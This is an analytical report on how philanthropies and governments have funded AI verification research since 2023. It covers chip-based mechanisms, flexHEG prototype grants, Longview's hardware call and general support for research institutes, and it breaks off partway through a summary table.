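# Funding for AI Verification Research from Philanthropies and Governments since 2023

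## What AI verification is and how funding for it is counted

AI verification means checking a party's claims about how it trains or uses AI, so that others can confirm it is complying with a rule or agreement. The party may be a company overseen by a regulator or a state that has an agreement with a rival. Much of the technology does not exist yet. In July 2026, staff of the leading AI developers signed a statement saying that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately and asking the US government to support work on them (Fortune, 2026). Philanthropies and governments have funded parts of that work since 2023.

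Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call such a limit a compute threshold, meaning a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Each state would then have to check the other's data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say the inspecting state must confirm both that the other side's declared work is what it claims to be and that there is no undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres. A visit to a data centre would confirm little, because the chips look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

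Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method they call compute accounting. An illustrative data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. A prohibited run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 6.9 million of them. If the inspecting state can confirm what the chips did for 15 million chip-hours, only 6.6 million remain, too few for the prohibited run at that site. Several sites could combine their unverified chip-hours, however, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

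### Three ways to confirm what the chips did

The most direct way to verify how AI chips are used is through the chips themselves. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a change to AI chips, the equipment around them or their low-level software that lets outsiders verify or limit how the chips are used. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that a chip's firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and match each snapshot to a declared training run. A match is evidence that the chip took part in that run, provided nobody has tampered with the firmware or stolen the chip's secret keys. Some of the groundwork is already available in recent Nvidia chips, which have a feature called confidential computing that protects data during processing.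 Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this feature is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to build openly vetted security designs, tamper-proofing and a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and chipmakers then have to adopt them. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. Baker and colleagues class it with network taps, but it is a HEM under the definition above.

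A proof of training is evidence that a model resulted from a stated training procedure and stated data. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the data, the settings and periodic saved copies of the weights, and the inspecting state tests whether that transcript leads to that model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested transcripts statistically. A language model fits the data it has just seen slightly better than older data, so each saved copy should carry a trace of the segment that came before it. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, testing 1% of the data exposed saved copies that the researchers had faked by blending two real ones. The same test missed extra data added to a segment, which the inspector could catch only by noticing an unusual jump in the weights and retraining the segment.

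The method does not cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance, and it requires the developer to disclose data, weights and code. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for disclosure, but Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic methods were too inefficient for the largest training runs. The missing pieces are mostly software, namely faster proof systems and tests that a determined forger cannot fool. Even a perfect proof covers only the run it describes, so proofs of training also need some form of compute accounting to check that the developer did nothing else.

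Data-centre monitoring works from outside the chip, so it suits hardware already installed. Network taps copy the traffic between chips or across the building's outside link, and power sensors record how heavily the machines are used. Recomputation then re-runs a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how two hostile states might do this without exposing secrets. The taps send the inspecting state only hashes, short fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone altered the underlying data, while the data centre's owner stores the data itself. The inspecting state picks records at random, and the owner must feed them into a sealed evaluation room that releases only an answer in an agreed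 format. Sampling keeps the burden low because, if 1% of the records are illicit, 300 random checks will catch at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Most of the parts that have not yet been built are physical. Baker and colleagues list the taps and sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and small trusted clusters, along with software to estimate how much power a declared job should draw. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) thought that a scheme with purpose-built devices in data centres and one jointly verified facility was possible within a few years, with serious effort.

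Treaty designers tend to combine these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Four include on-chip mechanisms, four include devices outside the chip, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work. Seven of the eight also include inspectors. Finding data centres that a state has hidden is a separate research problem with its own tools, such as satellites, informants and chip registries.

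### Other meanings of the word

Funding announcements also use "verification" for work that has little or nothing to do with AI verification, and a careless total will include it. The most common example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a piece of software meets its specification. The two fields do overlap. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises the programme of a May 2026 workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers, which included formal verification alongside zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and analog sensors. A formally verified network tap, for instance, would be useful for AI verification. But a grant to prove that an aircraft's control code is correct does not fund checks on AI training.

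Chip-design verification is the routine testing of a circuit before manufacture and does not cover how customers later use the chip. Identity verification confirms that customers are who they claim to be. It is harder to separate from AI verification, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites banks' identity checks as a precedent for checking AI developers, and some treaty proposals would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips. General identity-checking software still does not count as AI verification.

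A June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) uses "verification" in another sense. It provides for "independent verification organizations", which would carry out third-party audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Funding for such audits is at most adjacent to AI verification.

### Counting rules

Funding is earmarked if the funder states that its purpose is AI verification. It is adjacent if the stated purpose is wider, such as AI safety or hardware security, and verification research may benefit from it. For example, RAND, the American research institute, acknowledges gifts from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) for research "at RAND's discretion". Money given on those terms is adjacent, even if RAND spends it on verification. An award to a specific verification project inside a broader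 programme counts as earmarked, but only for the amount of that award. This method undercounts support from programmes that fund verification without saying so. The alternative is to guess what share of each budget to include, and the guessed amounts would soon exceed the documented ones.

Funding for enforcing export controls on chips is also adjacent to AI verification funding. The 2026 paper *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* makes a reasonable case that export checks would be a trial run for AI agreements, but the paper is primarily about export enforcement, and budgets for that kind of work are primarily for enforcement too.

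Funding also passes through three stages. It is announced when a funder states an intention, committed when the funder makes an award to a named recipient, and paid when the funder transfers the money. Adding the figures for each stage counts the same money more than once. For example, a £10 million call that leads to £6 million of awards and £2 million of transfers in its first year would be wrongly counted as £18 million. Announced figures are the weakest evidence because funders may award less than they planned.

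This report gives amounts in the funder's currency, with the year of the announcement or award. Where a comparison needs dollars, the conversion is approximate and not adjusted for inflation. When one donor gives through another, the report counts the money once, at the organisation that does the research. For example, if a foundation gives $5 million to a fund, and the fund gives $1 million of it to a laboratory that designs network taps, the report counts $1 million as verification funding.

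Private investment is worth reporting but stays out of the totals, which cover philanthropies and governments. This excludes a good deal of funding. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected the firms that build and sell AI chips to do the large majority of the research on chip-based mechanisms. Public and private money can also support the same project. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing where a government-funded red team, which tries to break the system, controls the test plan. In that case, the totals should include only the public money for the red team and not investors' money in the company.

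### Research, pilots and deployment

Engineers rate a device's maturity by its technology readiness level (TRL), a scale devised by NASA that runs from 1, where someone has observed a basic principle, to 9, where the technology has been proven in use. Levels 5 and 6 mean that a prototype works in a relevant environment. The GPT-2 experiments would be at perhaps 3 or 4. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is trying to reach the middle of the scale by building a recomputation pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Physical inspection is far more mature than either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though labour-intensive.

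The relevant environment for a verification mechanism includes someone trying to cheat. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The same mechanism could be at readiness level 6 in a minimally adversarial setting and level 3 in an openly adversarial one, so a readiness level means little unless the reader knows which setting the rater assumed.

Research, pilots and deployment involve different kinds of spending. A research grant pays mainly for people and some computing time to answer an open question. A pilot also needs racks, sensors, secure rooms and a red team, and Baker and colleagues list research funding, pilot programmes and red teaming as separate needs. Deployment means equipping every monitored data centre and keeping the system running. Shavit separates upfront costs, such as modified chips and trusted clusters, from the running costs of pausing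 to save weights, storing them and re-running samples. The running costs probably grow with the total computing under inspection. Cankaya wants a retrofit to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but even 1% of $10 billion in hardware is $100 million. Data-centre owners or the parties to a treaty would presumably pay for deployment, so a research funder could achieve its aims without covering any of that cost.

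### The position in 2023

At the beginning of 2023, almost all of this was still theoretical. Shavit's paper appeared in March and offered a "high-level solution design" with a list of open problems. Shavit also conceded that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the plan required. A month later, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how states had verified nuclear agreements. The strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, but weaker predecessors did, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Baker was cautiously hopeful that the foreseeable difficulties would be manageable for AI if someone first developed private, secure and affordable ways to check the hardware, and if states started early with an incomplete system that they could improve.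 The GPT-2 experiments followed in July. At the turn of the year, CNAS found that commercial chips already had many of the necessary features, but that these were not hardened against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them.

These papers were funded by whatever support their authors happened to have. Baker worked mainly as an independent contractor with OpenAI's Policy Research Team, and the totals exclude corporate money. Choi and Shavit held Open Philanthropy AI Fellowships, which count as adjacent funding because they supported AI researchers in general. Shavit's own paper and the summary of the CNAS report name no funder. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (November 2023) presented the work closest to earmarked philanthropy,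 a collaboration between a non-profit and the company Mithril Security on hardware-backed governance tools. The only identifiable government funding for these papers was Choi's doctoral scholarship from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council.

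## Two philanthropic calls for chip-based verification, 2024 and 2025

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to a small group of donors, requested proposals to build flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM). In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, requested proposals for several kinds of HEMs. Unlike the earlier fellowships, both calls explicitly offered funding for verification.

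### What a flexHEG consists of

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design in detail. The enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the secure processor, which can read, block or encrypt it. The secure processor's firmware contains the rules. If two states agreed to limit each training run to 10²⁵ operations, for example, each secure processor could count the operations in its own share of the job, add the authenticated counts from the other chips, and refuse to load more instructions once the total reached the limit. A flexHEG is supposed to prevent violations, whereas Shavit's snapshots would let inspectors discover them afterwards.

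Nobody knows yet which rules states will want, so the guarantee is "flexible", meaning that the parties can change the rules without replacing the chips. New firmware takes effect only if a quorum of authorised parties signs it. If five governments held keys and the chips required four signatures, no single government could change the rules or block a change.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processor could shut the chip down unless its owner installs an update regularly, perhaps every three months. So that owners don't have to accept whatever the quorum decides next, any chip could revert to a minimal, permanently approved set of rules, such as a cap on how many chips can work together. A state that disliked the new rules could keep using its chips but would presumably lose the ability to train large models on them.

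Very little information has to leave the chip. Regulators send in updates, which the owner can compile from public source code, and the chip sends nothing back unless the owner has reviewed and approved it. Petrie and colleagues think the chips could even run without an outside network connection. This would suit a state that will not let a rival's inspectors see its workloads.

All of this depends on the enclosure. When its sensors detect an intrusion, the system wipes any secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo from the same month, suggests nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, as another option. The sensors also have to work while the chip is in a crate or a warehouse. The memo's suggestions include batteries, a power supply during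 shipment (as with refrigerated goods) and a fail-safe that ignites the nanothermite if the power runs out, which means a flat battery would also destroy the chip. The memo doesn't cover how to secure the factories that make and assemble the parts, though Petrie and colleagues think random inspections could be part of a solution.

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the design would work, but they did not know how secure it could be or how much computing performance per dollar buyers would lose. In a February 2025 talk, co-author David Dalrymple, known as davidad, broke the problem into six smaller ones, not all of which had complete solutions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a longer technical treatment from June 2025, includes options that require less of chipmakers, such as retrofitting hardware, changing only firmware or software, and repurposing existing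 network controllers.

Petrie and colleagues argued for outside money largely because of timing. They expected the research to take several years and wanted it to begin before governments had any use for it, noting that two years earlier there had been no apparent need for national AI safety institutes either. They also wrote in the memo that prototypes would lower the barriers to adoption for the firms that would make the chips and the governments that would require them.

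Petrie and colleagues also describe the design as an extended form of confidential computing, with commercial uses. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the examples of a developer proving that its model had passed a safety evaluation and a data centre proving that nobody had altered a customer's workload. If customers want such proofs, chipmakers have a reason to pay for some of the research. Philanthropy is more clearly needed for the parts that few customers would buy, such as a rulebook that several governments control and a chip that enforces it against the chip's owner.

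The memo was not a funding call, but it invited funders to reuse its ideas and wording. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did so within weeks.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in its call, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), that it would distribute $1 million to $4 million. Charities, companies and individuals could apply until 6 October 2024, and the fund expected to make awards by the end of December. Companies and individuals had to be in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia.

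The fund wanted teams to take components from readiness levels of 2 to 4 up to 6 or 7, and to build and document prototypes within 12 months. That is a fast schedule for hardware that has to survive attacks by a state, so the fund offered to pay more for faster work, with possible bonuses for teams that finished early. Applicants could propose a single component or a design on paper instead of the whole system. The fund was also willing to pay people to attack the design or challenge the assumptions behind it.

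The call did not require an unbreakable chip. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so an attack that needs expensive physical work on each one, and often fails, may cost a state more than it gains. This argument is fairly strong for large training runs but weaker where a single chip is worth attacking, for example because it holds valuable model weights or a key that would compromise other chips.

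By default, grantees had to publish their designs and code under open licences. A rival state has little reason to trust a mechanism it cannot inspect. The fund allowed exceptions for parts that would work less well if attackers knew the design, such as those that reveal tampering.

Four recommenders evaluated the applications, and two of them, Matthew "Vaniver" Gray and Richard Mallah, let the fund publish their names. The fund sets amounts through the S-Process ("Simulation Process"). For every application, each recommender enters a marginal utility function, an estimate of how much good each further dollar would do. A recommender might think, for example, that the first $200,000 would be extremely useful to a laboratory because it would pay for a prototype, and that anything beyond $500,000 would add little. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates during the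 round. The donors also enter functions, which express how much they value deferring to each recommender. The software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, and the donors make final adjustments.

The system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them quite like. A large grant therefore does not show that the four agreed, although none of them publicly objected to any grant in this round. The amounts reflect the recommenders' estimates of value, so they are a poor guide to project costs.

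In its published results, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $4.1 million, slightly above its range. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million, and biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

| Recipient | Type | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
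| Earendil, Security Layers Project | Company | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | Company | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | University | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | Company | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
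| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (two-thirds) and University of Massachusetts Amherst (one-third) | Universities | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila, a Quebec AI institute | Research institute | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

Three companies received $3,032,000, or 74% of the money. Four universities shared $1,016,000, or 25%, and the remaining 1% went to Mila and the Center for AI Safety. Earendil received the most, $1,342,000 across its two projects. Earendil and Amodo together received 63% of the round, so its success depended heavily on them.

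Borgeson contributed to every grant, while Tallinn funded only companies and the Future of Life Institute funded only universities and non-profits. Because this split exactly matches the recipients' legal form, it was probably an administrative arrangement, perhaps because a charity finds it harder to give money to businesses. It does not show that Tallinn rated the companies' research above the universities'.

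The fund describes each grant as "general support", either for the recipient or, in Earendil's case, for a named project. The money is still earmarked, because the fund restricted the round to flexHEG research and required applicants to state what they would deliver and by when. But a grantee with general support can probably move money between projects more easily than one with a detailed research contract.

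The $4.1 million counts as committed, although the fund warned that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult or slow to finalise. The fund's results do not record any transfers.

### Later and separate grants from the same fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee makes grants that nobody has applied for. Tallinn and two of the fund's advisers discuss candidates with a few anonymous voters, who approve or reject each one. The committee's 2024 list includes another $900,000 of Tallinn's money for flexHEG prototyping. Saturn Data, a company, received $500,000, and Lightcone Infrastructure received $200,000 through the Center for Applied Rationality. Jacob Lagerros is listed twice for $100,000 each, also through the Center for Applied Rationality. The two entries are identical, so one may be an accidental duplicate, which would reduce the total to $800,000.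 The list gives only the year, so some of these grants may predate the main flexHEG round.

Including these grants, the fund earmarked about $5.0 million for flexHEGs in 2024. Tallinn provided 72% of that, which made the research unusually dependent on one donor's continued interest, even for a small field.

The interest may not have continued. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists no other flexHEG round up to 2025. The fund's main round in 2024 came to $19.86 million, so flexHEGs received about 17% of the money in that year's two rounds. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers $34.33 million of recommendations, with no grant labelled as flexHEG work. None of the companies or universities from the flexHEG round appears in it. The Center for AI Safety does, with $289,000 for general support, which is adjacent funding.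 The 2025 list covers most, but not all, of that round's recommendations, so a small hardware grant could be missing.

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million and added special rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It had no special round for verification hardware, but developers of such hardware could still apply to the main round.

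A one-off round is a reasonable way to find out whether a design works, but it is less suitable for finishing the design. A team that met the 12-month target would have had a prototype around the end of 2025 and then needed a larger sum for red-teaming and a second version.

### What the grantees have built

The fund's money helped produce a way to destroy a chip. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025, a hardware engineer credited the fund and the Good Forever Foundation with financial support but didn't specify a grant. The engineer wanted something cheaper and simpler than nanothermite and chose commercial detonators from the oil industry, which cost about $9 each.

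The talk reports eight tests on the Nvidia P100, a chip from 2016. Six used detonators and two used other explosives. The detonators pulverised the chip twice and knocked it loose once. In the other three detonator tests, the chip survived or the result was unclear. In one of the two clear successes, the apparatus was buried in sand, a setup no data centre would use. These results support the conclusion that a well-positioned detonator can destroy a chip, which is weaker than the engineer's claim that the method is reliable.

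The fund's call had asked for a way to disable chips without significant new safety hazards. The engineer left the safety requirement for later. Future work includes a container that people could ship and handle without an explosives licence, and a connection to a sensor that detects tampering. The sensor may be the harder problem, because a false alarm would destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would steadily lose some even if false alarms were rare.

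TamperSec is working on the enclosure. In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h described a product that prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, so that attackers cannot steal model weights or disable a governance mechanism. The company was looking for an electronic engineer, an embedded systems engineer and a business developer. The engineers' work would include sensor layers that detect tampering. The notice is decent evidence that TamperSec is developing a product, but it provides no evidence that the enclosure would stop a capable attacker. Results from an independent red team would be much more informative about that.

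Amodo received the largest single grant and is now building its recomputation pilot, which does not need a flexHEG. The grant was for general support, so it may have paid for some of this work or for the engineers who later did it. This report does not establish the results of the other grants.

### Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call

In Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* (2025), the organisation expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. It accepted applications until 6 June 2025, from any country and any type of organisation, and was primarily interested in five kinds of work:

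- designs and prototypes of HEMs
- enclosures that protect HEMs from tampering and fit existing hardware
- red-teaming of new and existing security mechanisms
- an FRO to build flexHEGs
- workshops and conferences for researchers in the field

Longview prioritised mechanisms that could realistically be in use within one to five years. It wanted them to work on leading Nvidia chips, preferably through a firmware update or an added device, since a new chip design takes years to reach data centres. This preference also suits the likely applicants, such as university laboratories, which can build an enclosure around an Nvidia chip but must rely on Nvidia to change the chip itself.

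Longview accepted that the major chipmakers might eventually design and manufacture any HEM that was used, so it asked applicants to explain how work outside those companies would matter. Applicants could build something usable soon, perhaps to sell to chipmakers, or make a proof of concept to persuade companies and policymakers. They could also answer technical questions for later developers or write protocols for using HEMs through software. If chipmakers do most of the research, as CNAS expected, philanthropic grants probably achieve the most by changing what those companies choose to build.

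#### The mechanisms Longview wanted

Location verification was the most detailed of Longview's four priorities for designs and prototypes. Servers in known places send a signal to a chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds puts the chip within roughly 500 kilometres of the server.

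Longview wanted location accuracy of about 100 to 500 kilometres, which would be enough to tell most pairs of countries apart except near a border. A prototype already existed, but its security depended on the server's main processor, which the chip's owner may control. Researchers also had to find out whether an attacker could extract the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone with that key could answer on behalf of a chip that was somewhere else.

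Offline licensing would require a chip to hold a valid, signed licence to run at full speed. Longview asked whether current Nvidia chips could support this and how the licensing body should protect its signing keys.

A bandwidth limiter would restrict outgoing traffic from the machines that store model weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a thief would need almost two months to copy 500 gigabytes. A limit in ordinary software is easy to write, but an insider with access to the system could switch it off, so Longview wanted one that resists tampering. It suggested competitions in which some teams build limiters and others try to get around them.

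The fourth priority was analog sensors, which estimate what chips are doing from their power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions. They might distinguish a training run from a model answering customers' questions. Many of these sensors would sit outside the chip, so an award for them would belong under data-centre monitoring, even though Longview included them in a call for HEMs.

Longview was open to other designs, including checks on how many chips are connected at high speed and private ways for owners to prove what their chips have computed. It also offered to fund papers on hidden backdoors in hardware, which could make a state distrust any mechanism its rival helped build.

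#### How much of the call was for verification

Longview described the call as funding research on HEMs "for AI verification", so the whole sum is earmarked for verification. The individual awards are harder to classify, because Longview was interested in mechanisms for enforcing export controls, protecting model weights from theft and verifying international agreements. The call presents location verification mainly, and licensing partly, as a tool for export controls, and bandwidth limiters mostly as a protection against theft. Only the analog sensors are primarily a way to check how someone is using AI.

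An award for location checks on exported chips would count as adjacent funding, so Longview may have awarded the full $10 million with much less than that going to AI verification in the strict sense. This is less of a problem for the flexHEG round, because the fund designed it around verifying and enforcing agreements.

#### Which attackers a mechanism should stop

Longview used CNAS's classification of adversaries. Minimal adversaries, such as typical companies, are not looking for ways to break the rules, and Longview thought that others could verify their behaviour without HEMs. Overt adversaries may break the rules with little concern about being caught, and Longview thought HEMs probably could not stop them from tampering. Longview focused on covert adversaries, which will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. A mechanism can deter them even if it can be broken, especially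 if inspections and cameras make tampering more likely to be detected.

Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both wanted to make attacks unattractive rather than impossible. Their aims were closer in practice than the flexHEG documents' demand for resistance to state-level attackers suggests. Longview was more explicit about the limit. A state that has decided to abandon an agreement openly has no reason to fear detection, so HEMs of the kind Longview wanted could provide a warning and perhaps some delay, but could not guarantee compliance.

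Longview wanted enclosures that detect an intrusion, respond to it or leave evidence for a later inspection. It left open whether to enclose a single chip, a circuit board, a tray or a whole rack. Enclosing whole racks would take fewer enclosures, but technicians would have to open each one more often for repairs. The enclosure also has to let heat out, whether the data centre cools its chips with air or liquid. Longview thought FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware, was a good starting point, but that AI chips would need new research. It also welcomed plans for a much larger programme, such as one run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

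Longview wanted red teams to attack the security features that many HEMs would share, such as secret key storage and the firmware check at startup. It was particularly interested in flaws that nobody can patch after manufacture, because a chipmaker has to learn about those before it finishes the next design. The work could take the form of a dedicated team, a closed competition for vetted experts or an open competition. Dedicated teams seem most useful for expensive physical attacks, which few entrants to an open competition could afford.

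#### The proposed flexHEG organisation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had divided its round into nine grants. Longview was instead considering seed money for a single focused research organisation, where full-time engineers and researchers would develop flexHEGs. It suggested an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million and hoped for working flexHEGs within two to three years. The organisation did not yet exist, and Longview invited people with experience in hardware design, manufacturing and security to come forward as founders.

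There is a good argument for funding a single organisation. The secure processor, enclosure and firmware have to work together, and a weakness in any one can defeat the others. Separate grantees can each finish a component without anyone being responsible for the whole. But a single organisation concentrates the money on one design, and some of the six problems Dalrymple identified still had no solution when Longview was looking for founders.

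The range of $2 million to $10 million also covers organisations of very different sizes. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $2 million pays for eight years of one engineer's work and $10 million for 40, before any spending on equipment. Longview expected the design to need "many person-years". Over three years, $2 million would pay for fewer than three engineers, which looks like too few to build a secure processor and an enclosure and then defend both against expert attackers.

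Longview listed the FRO among the five kinds of work that the call would support, and gave the same range for the FRO as for the whole call. Adding the two ranges to get $4 million to $20 million would therefore risk counting the same money twice. Tallinn, one of the earlier funders, also gave Longview $700,000 for general support in 2024. This is adjacent funding and should not be added to any HEM awards that Longview later made.

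Longview aimed to answer initial expressions of interest within a month and to decide on full applications within three months of receiving them, so it should have made most decisions by about the end of 2025. This report does not establish who received awards, how much they received or whether anyone founded the FRO, so the $2 million to $10 million is only an announced sum.

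## Philanthropic support outside the two calls

The calls for chip-based verification paid mostly for engineering. Donors also fund the institutes that write designs and feasibility studies, usually through unrestricted general support, and verification researchers can apply to broader calls on AI safety, security and governance. These sources provide far more money than the roughly $5.0 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund earmarked for flexHEGs in 2024, but donors have earmarked hardly any of it for verification.

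### General support for research institutes

Baker and colleagues began their study of verification at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center on their own initiative, without a client. They funded it from operating income and gifts. They list ten donors who made or recommended the gifts, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, but don't give amounts.

Some of the amounts are available elsewhere. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants and publishes a database of them. Its entry *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024) lists a $6 million gift in August 2024. Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to use the money, and he allocated it to the centre. Tallinn added about $1 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round,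 according to *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* on Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records.

Open Philanthropy gave another $21 million to wider programmes at RAND. In April 2023, it gave $5.5 million for a policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures lists $10.5 million under *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), and $2.5 million under each of *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The $10.5 million gift and the 2025 gift also supported RAND's graduate school and a research centre on China. The research fund may have paid for some verification work, but the grant descriptions are too broad to tell.

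Outsiders cannot calculate verification's share of RAND's funding from its accounts, because RAND does not divide the figures by centre or project. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025, including $59.2 million in contributions and $32.2 million from foundations. As a rough guess, the verification paper cost about $500,000, or 8% of the $6 million gift, assuming its three RAND authors spent two years of full-time work on it between them, at $250,000 a year. The totals exclude this guess.

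The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led *Verification for International AI Governance*, whose 27 authors came from about 20 organisations. The acknowledgements list reviewers, copy editors and a typesetter, but no funder. The most relevant grant, described in Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), is £4.25 million (about $5.4 million) over four years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025 to create a technical AI governance programme for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Verification fits within that subject, but the grant came only four months before the report, so it probably paid for little of the work. The authors' employers presumably covered most of their time, so general support for one institute can subsidise a report from another.

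The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies AI policy, compute governance and international governance, was one of those employers. One of its researchers, Onni Aarne, co-wrote the 2024 flexHEG design. Open Philanthropy recommended general support grants of about $2.9 million in January 2024, a figure it later revised, and $0.8 million in April 2024 (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)*). Another general support grant, of $11.5 million over two years, followed in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Tallinn contributed up to $572,000 in general support in 2025, including a matching pledge of $300,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*.

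IAPS is also the best example of what such support can achieve. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver credits the institute with being the first to promote location verification publicly. The Trump administration later mentioned the idea in its AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. Chaver is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and so has some stake in its grantees' success, but the example still shows that a few researchers with flexible funding helped persuade a chipmaker to build the feature. The main use of location checks is export control, though, so even this success is adjacent to AI verification rather than part of it.

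The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works more directly on the subject. Naci Cankaya's plan for network taps and a sealed evaluation room was a MIRI working paper, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the paper on compute accounting, works there. The team's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* examines trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a chip that can record which software runs and restrict what it does.

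MIRI spent about two decades on technical research into safe AI and now concentrates on warning about the race to superintelligence, so verification is not its main focus. MIRI (2025) sought $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. It raised just over $1.8 million from 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to close the gap, and that Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards.

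| Institute | General or broad support | Stage | Examples of verification work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $7.0 million, 2024–2025 | Committed | Six layers of verification for international agreements |
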